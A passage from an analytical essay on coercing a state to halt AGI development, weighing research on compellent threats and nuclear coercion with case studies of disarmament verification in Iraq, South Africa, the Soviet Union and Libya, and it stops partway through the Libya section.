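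The record of restraint is the more useful result for a coercer, since it doesn't make threats less credible. A single five-year episode was also enough for it to work. But that episode was a different island dispute with a different neighbour, and no state has a record of sparing a rival that gave up AGI. The researchers suspect that promises matter most when likely future demands resemble the present one, because giving in then shows how the target will respond next time. They leave this for later work. If they are right, an AI halt is a hard case for a coercer, since one that had won a ban on new data centres would probably next want limits on training runs or research.

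The respondents were members of the public, who may respond differently from leaders. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that an effect found among the public should also appear among officials, perhaps at a different size, because ordinary people should pay less attention than officials to what a coercer will do later. Respondents who more closely resembled policymakers gave similar results, which supports the direction of the effect, though everyone in the sample was American and nobody's own government or life was at risk. The effects are also small compared with the differences between people, with China's record explaining less than 2% of the variation in how strongly respondents wanted to resist.

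The islands are a bigger problem, because the United States would have been giving up a claim on behalf of Japan. That claim is worth far less than a lead in AGI, and if V is large enough, the promise is irrelevant. The United States would also have complied by making a public announcement, so the experiment measured belief in the promise when the coercer could easily see that the target had obeyed.

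### What the success rates count

Real threats often fail. Pauly opens with four success rates, three for the United States and one for coercers in general:

- 18% of American threats, from Blechman and Kaplan's 1978 study;
- 29%, from George and Simons in 1994;
- 31%, from Robert Art in 2003;
- 36% for "stronger" coercers of any nationality, from Sechser's data, where stronger means spending more on the military.

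He also cites a 2018 review by Alexander Downes that puts the average across the major studies at 35%.

The studies cover different periods and coercers, and they define success differently. Art's 31% figure comes from his work on a volume he edited with Patrick Cronin. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* says the same volume covers fifteen prominent American cases, none of them a complete success, so the 31% presumably includes partial successes. A coercer afraid of a surviving AGI project would not consider a partial halt even a partial success.

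*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), the largest of these counts and the most explicit about its rules, lists 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded that another make a material change and threatened force if it didn't. The demand to abandon AGI combines orders that would qualify with orders that would not. An order to close working data centres would qualify, even if the coercer delivered it in private. Sechser includes Robert Kennedy's private threat to the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis because the Soviets clearly believed that the president had approved it. An order not to start the next training run would not qualify, because Sechser leaves out demands to reverse a policy that the target has not yet carried out, such as China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea.

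He also leaves out threats without explicit demands, since those might fail only because the target misunderstood them. This is sensible for a dataset, but a demand to "stop developing AGI" could easily fail for the same reason, so a success rate drawn from clear demands probably overstates how often it would work.

The same rule excludes threats that succeeded through hints. Sechser thinks this matters less for compellence than for deterrence, because it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action, such as withdrawing an army from a province by a set date. It is easier to hint that a government should let a data centre project lapse, and both governments might prefer to keep such a threat secret. Private threats that failed may also be missing, so nobody can say whether the published rates are too low or too high.

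More important for the assurance problem, the rates measure whether the coercer got what it asked for, not whether it then left the target alone. After the First World War, Britain and France repeatedly made new reparations demands on Germany, each with a new threat of force, and Sechser counts these as separate episodes. An episode in which Germany conceded counts as a success for the coercers even if another demand followed, which to Germany would look like the demand for a second mile in Schelling's example.

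The failures are also ambiguous because the totals record a refusal as defiance whether the government thought the coercer was bluffing or expected an attack in any case. Sechser's count includes threats that may have been insincere, such as those by leaders who meant to attack whatever the target did, because the target could not have been sure of this at the time. Some scholars describe the American ultimatum to Iraq in 2003 as a threat of this kind. A stronger threat is the remedy when the target suspects a bluff, but it could make the problem worse when the target expects an attack regardless.

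*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) examined more than 200 threats and found that targets give in more readily when they do not expect further challenges. Targets were more likely to resist a coercer that was nearby, had a history of aggression against them or could project power over long distances. Sechser acknowledges that the data cannot prove that fear of future demands caused the resistance.

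The result for power projection runs against the survey, where greater power made people less willing to resist. Being able to send forces a long way should make a threat more believable, but the targets of such coercers held out more often. One explanation is that governments facing a powerful coercer already believed the threat, so additional power mainly made them worry about what would follow. That would fit the survey researchers' warning, though the two studies measure power differently and the comparison is loose. Sechser's result suggests that targets would be more likely to resist a nuclear-armed coercer with long-range missiles, however far away it was.

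### Whether nuclear weapons help

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann asked in a 2017 book whether nuclear-armed states are better at coercion. They found fifty compellent threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser's data, and these were no more effective than threats by states without nuclear weapons. When the target was also nuclear-armed, having a larger arsenal did not help either. They argue that this is because coercers rarely have enough at stake to use nuclear weapons, usually have conventional forces that could achieve the same goal, and would face an enormous international backlash for using them.

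Other scholars who counted crises got more favourable results. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that a state is more likely to prevail when it has a nuclear monopoly, but this advantage shrinks or disappears when both sides have nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal tends to win.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, object to both camps because most of the cases in these datasets involve a state that has nuclear weapons but never threatens to use them. The crisis counts are also flawed because a crisis may not involve a compellent threat. Downes and Glaser searched for demands backed by a spoken or tacit nuclear threat and found only ten since 1945, of which about 30% worked. The plausible successes are the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats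 to China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis, in which both superpowers got some of what they wanted. With only ten cases, reclassifying one would change the success rate by ten percentage points, and Sechser and Fuhrmann call the Soviet success of 1969 "feeble".

The fifty threats are the closer comparison for a threat to bomb data centres with conventional missiles while nuclear weapons stay in reserve. But Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for them fits the AI case badly. They allow that nuclear weapons could provide leverage if the stakes were exceedingly high or the coercer's conventional forces were inadequate, but they think such conditions are exceedingly rare. A coercer afraid that AGI would nullify its deterrent could easily meet both. The average over fifty lesser disputes is therefore a poor guide to how seriously the target should take such a threat.

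Downes and Glaser also doubt that the balance of forces can be used to predict the odds of success. Governments base their decisions to enter a dispute, and to stay in it, partly on that balance. Those that expect to lose drop out early, and those still involved when a nuclear threat is made tend to care a great deal about the outcome. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked their statistics for a related bias, that nuclear-armed states make threats only when the stakes are highest. They found no sign of it, but they did not examine selection in their case studies.

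Downes and Glaser make an exception for surprise threats. A target that never expected a nuclear threat has not yet taken the other side's arsenal into account, so a lopsided nuclear balance can force it to back down. Japan in 1945 is the clearest example. A leading AI state today would already know about its rival's arsenal, and strategists have been publishing proposals to threaten AGI projects for some time. If it was still racing when an ultimatum arrived, it would probably have already accepted some risk of receiving one. States that had slowed down for fear of attack would never receive an ultimatum, so they would not appear in counts of threats.

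This debate is almost entirely about whether nuclear threats are believable. A nuclear arsenal does nothing to show that the coercer will stop after the target complies. In the Cuban case, the Soviet Union was also removing missiles that American aircraft could photograph, so the United States could check the removal for itself. None of the ten threats is a precedent for surrendering something the target could copy.

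### Crisis games

Games put experts, and sometimes former officials, in a situation that has no historical record. In Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has run since 2019, participants play government leaders and company executives during the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the frontrunner from deploying a radically transformative system. This supports the idea that a lagging state might be frightened enough to attack. It is weak evidence of how often real states would do so, since players lose nothing by starting a war, and it does not show whether the frontrunner would have believed an offer to spare it if it stopped.

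*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a different game that bears more directly on the promise, a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the United States and China that Swaine helped to organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One game can't show how often such misreadings happen, but neither the survey nor the counts could have detected this one. Respondents in the island experiment read a plain description of China's past behaviour, whereas a government under an AI ultimatum would have to interpret the coercer's behaviour for itself. A coercer that pulled its bombers back to safer bases might mean to lower the tension but appear to be protecting them from retaliation.

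## Proving that a secret weapons programme has ended: Iraq, South Africa and the Soviet Union

Governments have tried before to convince suspicious rivals that a secret weapons programme was over. Iraq destroyed most of its forbidden weapons in 1991 but could not persuade the United States of this over the next twelve years. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before disclosing that they had existed, and inspectors eventually accepted its account. Russia announced in 1992 that it was ending the biological weapons programme it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and no outsider has been able to confirm that it did. Iraq is the closest of the three to a state facing an ultimatum to abandon AGI development, because only Iraq faced invasion if it failed to convince.

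### How Iraq lost its proof

The Security Council resolution that set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire in April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also kept in place economic sanctions that were ruining the country. A new UN commission inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear one. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), in a seminar on the Iraqi archives, stresses that nothing in the resolution made sanctions relief automatic once Iraq disarmed. The Security Council would decide when Iraq had done enough, and several of its members had just been at war with Iraq.

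Iraq's weapons scientists wanted to declare everything at once, because they didn't think they could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, overruled them, and Iraq declared only what it believed outsiders already knew. Its intelligence services complained that they could not keep up the pretence for even a few months, and inspectors soon photographed a convoy of about 85 trucks carrying equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, offered Iraqi officials a way out by suggesting that they had misread the resolution. They still denied having a programme, but admitted to one shortly afterwards.

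Iraqi officials still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. They secretly burned them, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground instead of handing them over. Several later explained independently that they had expected an attack if they confessed to still more weapons. According to a CIA retrospective that Pauly cites, Iraq also destroyed most of the records that could have confirmed the destruction. After his capture, Saddam admitted that it had been a mistake to destroy the weapons without UN supervision.

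It was a mistake because the inspectors were working out a sum:

weapons remaining = weapons acquired − weapons used − weapons destroyed

If Iraq could establish any of these quantities only within a range, the remainder was also a range, and nobody could show that it was zero. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which reported its findings in *Regime Strategic Intent* and its companion chapters, searched Iraq after the invasion with free access to the country and most of the former leadership in custody. Iraq had declared 157 bombs filled with biological agents. The group established that Iraq had destroyed at least 132, leaving up to 25 unaccounted for, but it wasn't sure that the declared total was correct. It thought that any surviving bombs would contain only degraded agent. An occupying army could accept this uncertainty more easily than a government deciding whether to go to war.

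### The cheater's dilemma

According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), Iraq had put itself in a position where further revelations made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq usually responded by admitting what inspectors could already prove. For example, it acknowledged a planned centrifuge plant at Al-Furat and a weapons research site at Al-Atheer after inspectors produced evidence of them. American officials called this "cheat and retreat".

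In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to preserve future options, not because it feared exposure of its past. Braut-Hegghammer considers this judgement reasonable for the time but says nobody seriously revisited it. Within a year, UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. Officials who already believed Iraq was preserving its options could interpret every gap in the accounts as evidence of hidden weapons.

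Old lies also limited what Iraq could safely confess. By early 1995 inspectors had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden the biological work inside its chemical declarations, so an admission would reopen files that were nearly closed. As a compromise, the regime admitted producing biological agents in bulk but denied ever putting them into weapons. The denial was hard to believe, since there is little other reason to make such quantities. Iraq also had crimes to hide. Its security services had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials.

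The inspectors had better grounds for suspicion than most accounts suggest. Pauly writes that Iraq had destroyed its programme by 1992, which is roughly right for finished weapons. But the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq greatly expanded its biological plant at Al Hakam between 1992 and 1994, and concluded that it abandoned the biological programme only in late 1995. Iraq's assurances in 1993 included a false account of that plant.

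Kamel quarrelled with Saddam's relatives and fled to Jordan in August 1995. The regime didn't know what he would say, so it listed what he knew and set out to disclose it all. Officials packed documents, computer disks and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. The CIA later recognised this as a genuine attempt to come clean while blaming Kamel for the concealment. Kamel told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. But at the time, the boxes mostly persuaded Western governments that Iraq was very good at hiding things. The CIA wrote in a retrospective quoted by Time that proof of someone's skill at deception strongly affects any later judgement of them.

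This reaction is only partly prejudice, because a late confession is also evidence about the inspectors, who in this case had missed biological warheads for four years. In the earlier numerical example, if a confession persuades the coercer that its inspectors find only 50% of hidden projects rather than 80%, the probability it assigns to a hidden project after a clean search rises from 8% to 18%. A target that tells the truth can therefore end up less trusted than before, even by a reasonable coercer.

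### "Sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors"

After Kamel's defection, the inspectors asked how Iraq had hidden so much. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) summarises Gregory Koblentz's research on why Iraq refused to explain. Saddam had given the job of hiding weapons to the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected him from coups. American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams, and the United States had already tried to bring about a coup. Explaining the past deception would therefore have exposed Saddam's main defence against a coup to the government trying to organise one. Analysts in Washington took Iraq's refusal as a sign of hidden weapons. The case is a very clear example of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

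Iraqi officials were also losing hope that cooperation would bring any reward. In November 1993, after two years of objections, they had accepted permanent monitoring of key sites, expecting the Security Council to lift sanctions soon afterwards. France and Russia favoured easing sanctions step by step, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Congress made the overthrow of Saddam official US policy in October 1998.

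Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He reckoned Iraq had met 95% of the demands in three years and might spend ten more years on the last 5% without result. He told the same meeting that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw". Iraq suspended cooperation in August 1998, the inspectors left in December, and American and British aircraft and missiles struck Iraq within days.

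Pauly attributes the break mainly to Saddam's belief that compliance would never end the punishment. The Iraq Survey Group reports that sanctions were also weakening at the time. From late 1996 a UN programme let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, which rescued the economy and gave the regime opportunities for smuggling and kickbacks. By the end of 1999 sanctions were close to collapse in practice. So defiance was doing Iraq less harm while compliance was becoming less useful, and the records do not show how much each contributed to the break. A threat to bomb data centres would not weaken in the way an embargo does, though it could lose force if the coercer let several deadlines pass.

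### The last inspections

In November 2002, as American forces gathered, Iraq readmitted inspectors. Pauly concedes that this contradicts the argument that a target will defy demands if it expects punishment anyway. Iraq also cooperated more than it had in the 1990s. Saddam's officials ordered guards to let inspectors in even without an Iraqi escort, and they compiled a declaration thousands of pages long to show that no new programmes existed.

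The Iraqi officials' caution partly backfired. They removed historical details that Iraq had previously declared, because the equipment had both civilian and military uses and might look like a violation. Critics then accused Iraq of leaving things out. The officials also ordered staff never to mention nerve gas in any message, although Iraq had none, and to clean sites before visits so that residue from old programmes would not set off a false alarm. A state hiding weapons would have given the same orders, and when American intelligence intercepted fragments of them, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the fragments to the UN as proof of concealment.

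Saddam also could not guarantee that his government was obeying him. The official responsible for dealing with inspectors spent hours pleading with his staff to cooperate, telling them that the order was genuine and that the alternative was war. Some still refused. Scientists kept centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. The Iraq Survey Group found two scientists who had kept uranium enrichment documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative, and an official who had kept seed stocks for biological weapons until 2003. Some of Saddam's senior officials didn't believe him when he said Iraq had no weapons. Braut-Hegghammer largely blames this disorder for Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed. Pauly replies that the coercers also contributed, because they could not recognise openness when they got it.

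Early in 2003 Amer al-Saadi, a senior Iraqi weapons scientist, proposed ways to resolve the remaining questions about Iraq's destruction of weapons in 1991. Blix thought this work would take months, perhaps only weeks, and would largely, though not completely, answer the questions. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was telling the White House that its troops could not stay at high readiness through the summer heat, and the invasion began in March.

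### Could Iraq have proved it, and would proof have helped?

Iraq may have been unable to prove that it had complied, or it may not have expected proof to help. Both explanations are better than the popular one, that Saddam kept the world guessing on purpose to frighten Iran. Scholars have found no sign of such a policy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, and Iraq had been denying that it had weapons for a decade. Helfont traces the popular explanation to an FBI interrogation and to an Iraqi general's phrase, "deterrence by doubt", which the general later retracted.

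Iraq's inability to prove compliance began in the summer of 1991 and persisted, because even full cooperation in 2003 could not recover weapons burned twelve years earlier. That inability does not explain why Iraq kept lying about its biological programme until 1995, although it could have told the truth. Iraq's doubt that compliance would be rewarded explains that choice better, and also accounts for the break of 1998. The American side of the record matters more for explaining 2003. President Bush said publicly in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. Pauly also reports him saying privately in March 2003 that American forces would go in even if Saddam left the country.

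Political scientists still disagree about what the Bush administration could have learned from inspections. Debs and Monteiro, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, argue that the administration invaded Iraq mainly to prevent a suspected nuclear programme from shifting the balance of power. On their account, inspections that removed the suspicion might have prevented the war. A reply on the same blog objects that nearly everyone in the administration was already certain that Iraq was developing the weapons. If the reply is right, almost no inspection finding or evidence from Iraq could have changed the decision by then.

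Because Iraq doubted that it would get sanctions relief, it offered less evidence that it had disarmed, and the gaps gave the governments that opposed relief a respectable reason to refuse it. The doubt and the missing evidence needed different remedies. The Security Council could have dealt with the doubt by tying specific disarmament steps to specific reductions in sanctions. Iraq could have dealt with most of the problem of proof by destroying its weapons under supervision and preserving its records, but only if it had chosen to do so in the first few months.

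Even if Iraq had fully accounted for its past weapons and been believed, a coercer would still have had reason to fear that it could soon rebuild them. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam meant to do so once sanctions ended, and that Iraq moved its nuclear scientists into related jobs partly to preserve their skills. The evidence of his intention is weaker than the evidence that the weapons were destroyed, since he had no written plan and much of the evidence comes from what his lieutenants said they had understood. Whatever he intended, the Group estimated that in 2003 Iraq could have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months and restarted a small biological programme within weeks or months.

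### South Africa's uranium accounts

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs between 1979 and 1989. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and decided to end both apartheid and the bomb programme to bring the country out of isolation. Technicians dismantled the weapons, melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned the last of it to the state Atomic Energy Corporation by September 1991. South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and IAEA inspectors began work that autumn. De Klerk did not disclose the bombs publicly until March 1993.

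This order of events was deliberate. Pauly found a government letter of November 1989 summarising a meeting on how to join the treaty. Officials expected inspectors to detect traces of weapons-grade uranium even after three years of decontamination, so they planned to admit enriching uranium to that level, deny making weapons from it, and destroy some of the records. De Klerk accepted the plan. South African nuclear officials later explained that they had feared being treated as "another Iraq". That fear may explain their silence once inspections of South Africa began in 1991, but it cannot explain the 1989 plan, because Iraq's confrontation with inspectors did not start until after the Gulf War.

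The IAEA could do its main job without knowing about the bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.71% uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant separates it into a small enriched stream and a very large depleted one, and no uranium-235 vanishes on the way:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in depleted material and waste

Inspectors matched inputs to outputs at each declared facility, estimated how much enriched uranium the plants could have made, and compared the estimate with what South Africa had declared. If the declared stock fell well short, some of the missing uranium might be in a hidden bomb.

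Accounting for the uranium requires precise measurements. Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 710 kilograms of uranium-235. If the enriched stock contains 300 kilograms of uranium-235, the remaining 410 should be in nearly 100 tonnes of depleted material, at an average concentration of 0.41%. An error of 0.025 percentage points in that average corresponds to 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA considers that highly enriched uranium containing that much uranium-235 could be enough for a bomb.

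South Africa's nuclear accounts had this weakness. The country had never run a formal programme for measuring its depleted uranium, and it had estimated the contents of its waste drums from average ratios instead of measuring each one. The accounts did not quite balance. Inspectors judged that measurement uncertainty explained the discrepancy, but a small theft would have produced the same one. Staff later opened every drum and measured and categorised its contents, and the IAEA did not confirm until 2010 that no significant quantity was missing.

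In the meantime, the IAEA inspectors did not ask why South Africa had weapons-grade uranium. Its first report declared a few hundred kilograms, which it had no obvious civilian reason to possess. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," recalled Waldo Stumpf, a former head of the Atomic Energy Corporation. Three of the inspectors later wrote that they had recognised the stock as a possible sign of an abandoned weapons programme. South Africa had no obligation to declare what the uranium had been for, so the inspectors gave priority to finding all the material.

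After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA brought in weapons specialists and visited the factory where the bombs had been made. It also audited the transfer records between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that had built the weapons. The audit showed that the uranium sent to Armscor had come back, and in August 1994 the IAEA confirmed the dismantlement.

After that, other governments tolerated sixteen years of unresolved questions because they had little reason to worry. President Bush had lifted the main American sanctions on the day South Africa's treaty membership was ratified, before any inspection under the new agreement. The country was moving towards majority rule, had voluntarily put its uranium under inspection, and faced no threat of attack. A few missing kilograms would not have shifted the balance of power. An unfriendly government could have read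 the same evidence very differently, starting with the discovery that South Africa had concealed six bombs from inspectors for a year and a half.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s that also made vaccines and other medical products. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

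Western governments had hints of the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found their account plausible. Western governments got much better evidence in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the organisation from the inside. By then the programme had continued for more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

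Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because they did not want to weaken him at home. In January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites, where it saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols. At one institute an employee mentioned work on smallpox, but more senior staff then denied it. Soviet officials said everything they had shown was for defence against disease or biological attack.

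A Soviet team made a return visit to American sites that December. It included Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later took the name Ken Alibek. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but by Alibek's account Soviet officials had always assumed that this was a trick. He saw derelict and converted buildings and concluded that the American programme really had ended, but his superiors preferred their own theory and wanted a report that it had continued. He emigrated to the United States in 1992 and became the second major source on the Soviet programme.

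Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered its end. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, with free access and the right to take samples and interview staff. They agreed that visits to military sites would follow. British and American teams went to several former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited American and British sites, including Pfizer drug plants, and alleged that the United States had kept its own weapons capacity.

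The visits failed to settle the question for several reasons, the most basic being that the equipment had both civilian and military uses. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and operators can sterilise it between the two. A plant with far more capacity than its vaccine sales could justify might have been a weapons factory, a wartime reserve or ordinary Soviet overbuilding. Counting material, as inspectors had done with uranium in South Africa, was of little use because a few frozen vials are enough to regrow any amount of a germ. Russia's declaration of its past work was also incomplete, so visitors had no reliable list to check.

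The military laboratories were the other obstacle. Russia never agreed on terms for opening them, and it demanded matching access to Western military and commercial sites. The visits lapsed in the mid-1990s. Britain and the United States had more urgent business with Russia, including the security of its nuclear weapons, and did not press for access. Doubts remained, and since 2021 the US State Department has said in its compliance reports that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme.

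### What an AI programme has in common with them

| | Iraq | South Africa | Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical material | Mostly gone, after secret destruction | Measurable, and nearly all still present | Able to regrow from a small sample |
| Records | Partly destroyed, the rest distrusted | Good enough to reconcile, with gaps for waste | Incomplete, and closed at military sites |
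| Defectors | Exposed past lies and deepened distrust | Played no part in the verification | Revealed the size of the programme |
| Target's cooperation | Evasive at first, much fuller in 2002–03 | Full on uranium, evasive about bombs until 1993 | Partial at civilian sites, none at military ones |
| Coercer's tolerance of doubt | Very low | High | High in practice |

South Africa could conceal its past and still satisfy inspectors because they could check its present stock of uranium without relying on its honesty. AI chips are also physical objects, so inspectors could in principle compare the number a country bought with the number it can show them. But chips are more like the enrichment plant than the bomb. Model weights are more like the Soviet vials, since one surviving copy is as good as the original. An Iraqi official kept seed stocks for more than a decade, through hundreds of inspections,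 and something as small as a copy of the weights could easily survive a search too. Data centres are close to the fermenters, because the same machines can be used for forbidden and permitted work.

AI developers keep far better records than Iraq did. Training runs generate logs, which inspectors could compare with the records of suppliers and electricity companies, much as the IAEA compared Armscor's records with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation. A frightened government could easily lose this advantage by wiping its models and logs in the first days after an ultimatum so that inspectors would find nothing. That would repeat Iraq's mistake of 1991. The government would do better to freeze everything and wait for witnesses before deleting anything, though it would then still have the forbidden models as the deadline approached.

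Defectors can reveal that a secret project exists, but a lack of defectors doesn't prove that there is none, even in an industry whose staff change jobs often and talk a good deal. A coercer that thinks its rival is a year from AGI also couldn't wait as long as it took for Pasechnik to defect. And some leaks would come from people acting on their own. A researcher who took home a copy of the weights, as Iraqi scientists took home centrifuge designs, would put the government in breach without its knowledge.

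The three cases differed most in how the coercer treated doubt, and this probably mattered most to how they ended. Other governments gave South Africa the benefit of the doubt for years, although its accounts had gaps and its officials had lied. Iraq was invaded in 2003 despite offering more access than it ever had. Three cases with such different politics are too few to establish a general rule. But patience with South Africa depended on the missing material being unimportant. A state that issues an ultimatum over AGI does so because it thinks that one surviving project could end its security, so it probably would not wait the nearly two decades that the IAEA needed to finish with the drums.

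## What happened to states that complied: Libya and Iran

Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and eight years later Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in a 2015 agreement. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018 while Iran was complying with it, and American and Israeli forces have attacked Iran in two wars since. Both states gave outsiders much better evidence of compliance than Iraq did, so their later treatment is evidence about whether a target is safe once it has proved that it complied.

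### How Britain and the United States reassured Gaddafi

For years Muammar Gaddafi had little to gain by disarming because the United States wanted to remove him from power. It bombed one of his homes in 1986 and still sought his removal after a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in 1988. Pauly writes, "A demand to commit suicide allows for no bargaining space." In 1998 Britain and the United States separated their demands. UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial, while American sanctions would remain until it dealt with its weapons. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999 and the UN suspended its sanctions, so Gaddafi had one example of a concession that worked.

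American threats became far more believable after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Libya responded by expanding its nuclear programme. It paid at least $100 million to A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear equipment on the black market, for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges to enrich uranium.

In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that Libya wanted to settle the weapons question. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) describes the talks, drawing on interviews with participants. Kusa asked for a "sign of good faith" and did not mention verification. Steve Kappes, the CIA's negotiator, replied that the United States would offer nothing until it could verify that the programmes were gone. The Libyans also asked for non-aggression pacts and got much the same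 answer. Gaddafi suspected a trap, telling his foreign minister that the Americans and British would laugh at Libya, document its weapons and use that against him, as they had with Saddam Hussein.

The two governments hid the talks from those likely to derail them. President Bush had the CIA handle the talks because it was better at keeping secrets than the State Department. John Bolton, a senior official who opposed any accommodation with Libya, learned of the deal only after Libya had announced it. Nobody told Israel, which might have bombed the Libyan sites. Shortly before the first meeting, a former Israeli prime minister walked into the breakfast room of the Geneva hotel where it was to be held, and a British officer hurried to send the Libyans to another floor.

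British and American specialists visited Libya's weapons sites without even the IAEA knowing. A coercer could negotiate an AI halt just as secretly, but it could not keep the halt itself secret, because closing the data centres of companies with hundreds of millions of customers would alert everyone who might try to wreck the deal within hours.

The talks made little progress until October 2003, when the United States and Britain diverted the ship *BBC China* to an Italian port and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure at a press conference, but the White House stopped him, and a British officer told the Libyans privately instead. Within two weeks Libya had let in a team of specialists, though its officials still claimed they wanted only nuclear power. In November Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing the purchase with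 the head of the Libyan programme. Kappes remarked that in other circumstances Colin Powell might have talked about it at the UN. During a second visit in December, the Libyans admitted to a weapons programme and showed the specialists 25 tons of mustard agent and the bomb designs Khan had sold them.

Pauly and Tobey draw different lessons from this. Pauly thinks the private disclosures reassured Gaddafi, because a government looking for an excuse to attack would have publicised the evidence, and because he could now confess without revealing much that was new. Tobey puts more weight on Libya's realisation that it could not hide anything from opponents who seemed to know everything. Saif al-Islam's account supports Pauly's reading. He said the discreet handling of the ship had convinced his father of his opponents' good faith, although by then he had every reason to flatter them. Both effects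 were probably at work. A state coercing a rival over AGI could convince it that hiding was futile only if the state had penetrated the rival's secret projects as thoroughly as the CIA had penetrated Khan's network, and were willing to lose its sources. The CIA warned its main informant beforehand that the seizure would make Khan suspect a mole.

American troops captured Saddam in mid-December, when the deal was nearly complete. Gaddafi then hesitated and asked for assurances that he would not be next, whereas a simple theory of threats would predict that the capture hurried him along. Tony Blair telephoned him and promised that London and Washington would respond positively if he stated clearly that Libya had the programmes and would eliminate them. Libya made the announcement on 19 December.

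### What left Libya and what Libya received

More than 4,000 centrifuges and the bomb blueprints went to the United States, where the nuclear equipment ended up at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, according to Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*. By September 2004, everything Libya had bought from Khan's network had left the country. A few casks of highly enriched uranium remained until late 2009, when Gaddafi gave them up under American pressure.

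Shipping Libya's centrifuges to Tennessee made verification much simpler, because Libya could no longer use them to enrich uranium. The coercer didn't have to trust Gaddafi's intentions about those machines or send inspectors back to check them. A government could ship AI chips abroad in the same way, but shipping a copy of the model weights would not show whether it had kept other copies. Libya complied much better with the nuclear part of the bargain than with the chemical part. After Gaddafi fell, the new government declared an additional, smaller stock of mustard agent that he had hidden from chemical weapons inspectors.

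The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* reports that Libyan officials were frustrated by late 2004 because they had not received the security assurances they expected and the United States was behind schedule in lifting sanctions. The United States restored full diplomatic relations with Libya in May 2006. A month later, Britain and Libya signed a joint letter in which each promised not to threaten or use force against the other's territory or political independence, but the United States never made such a promise in writing.

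### Did the 2011 intervention break the deal?

In early 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces moved to crush the revolt. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his army, and in October rebels killed him.

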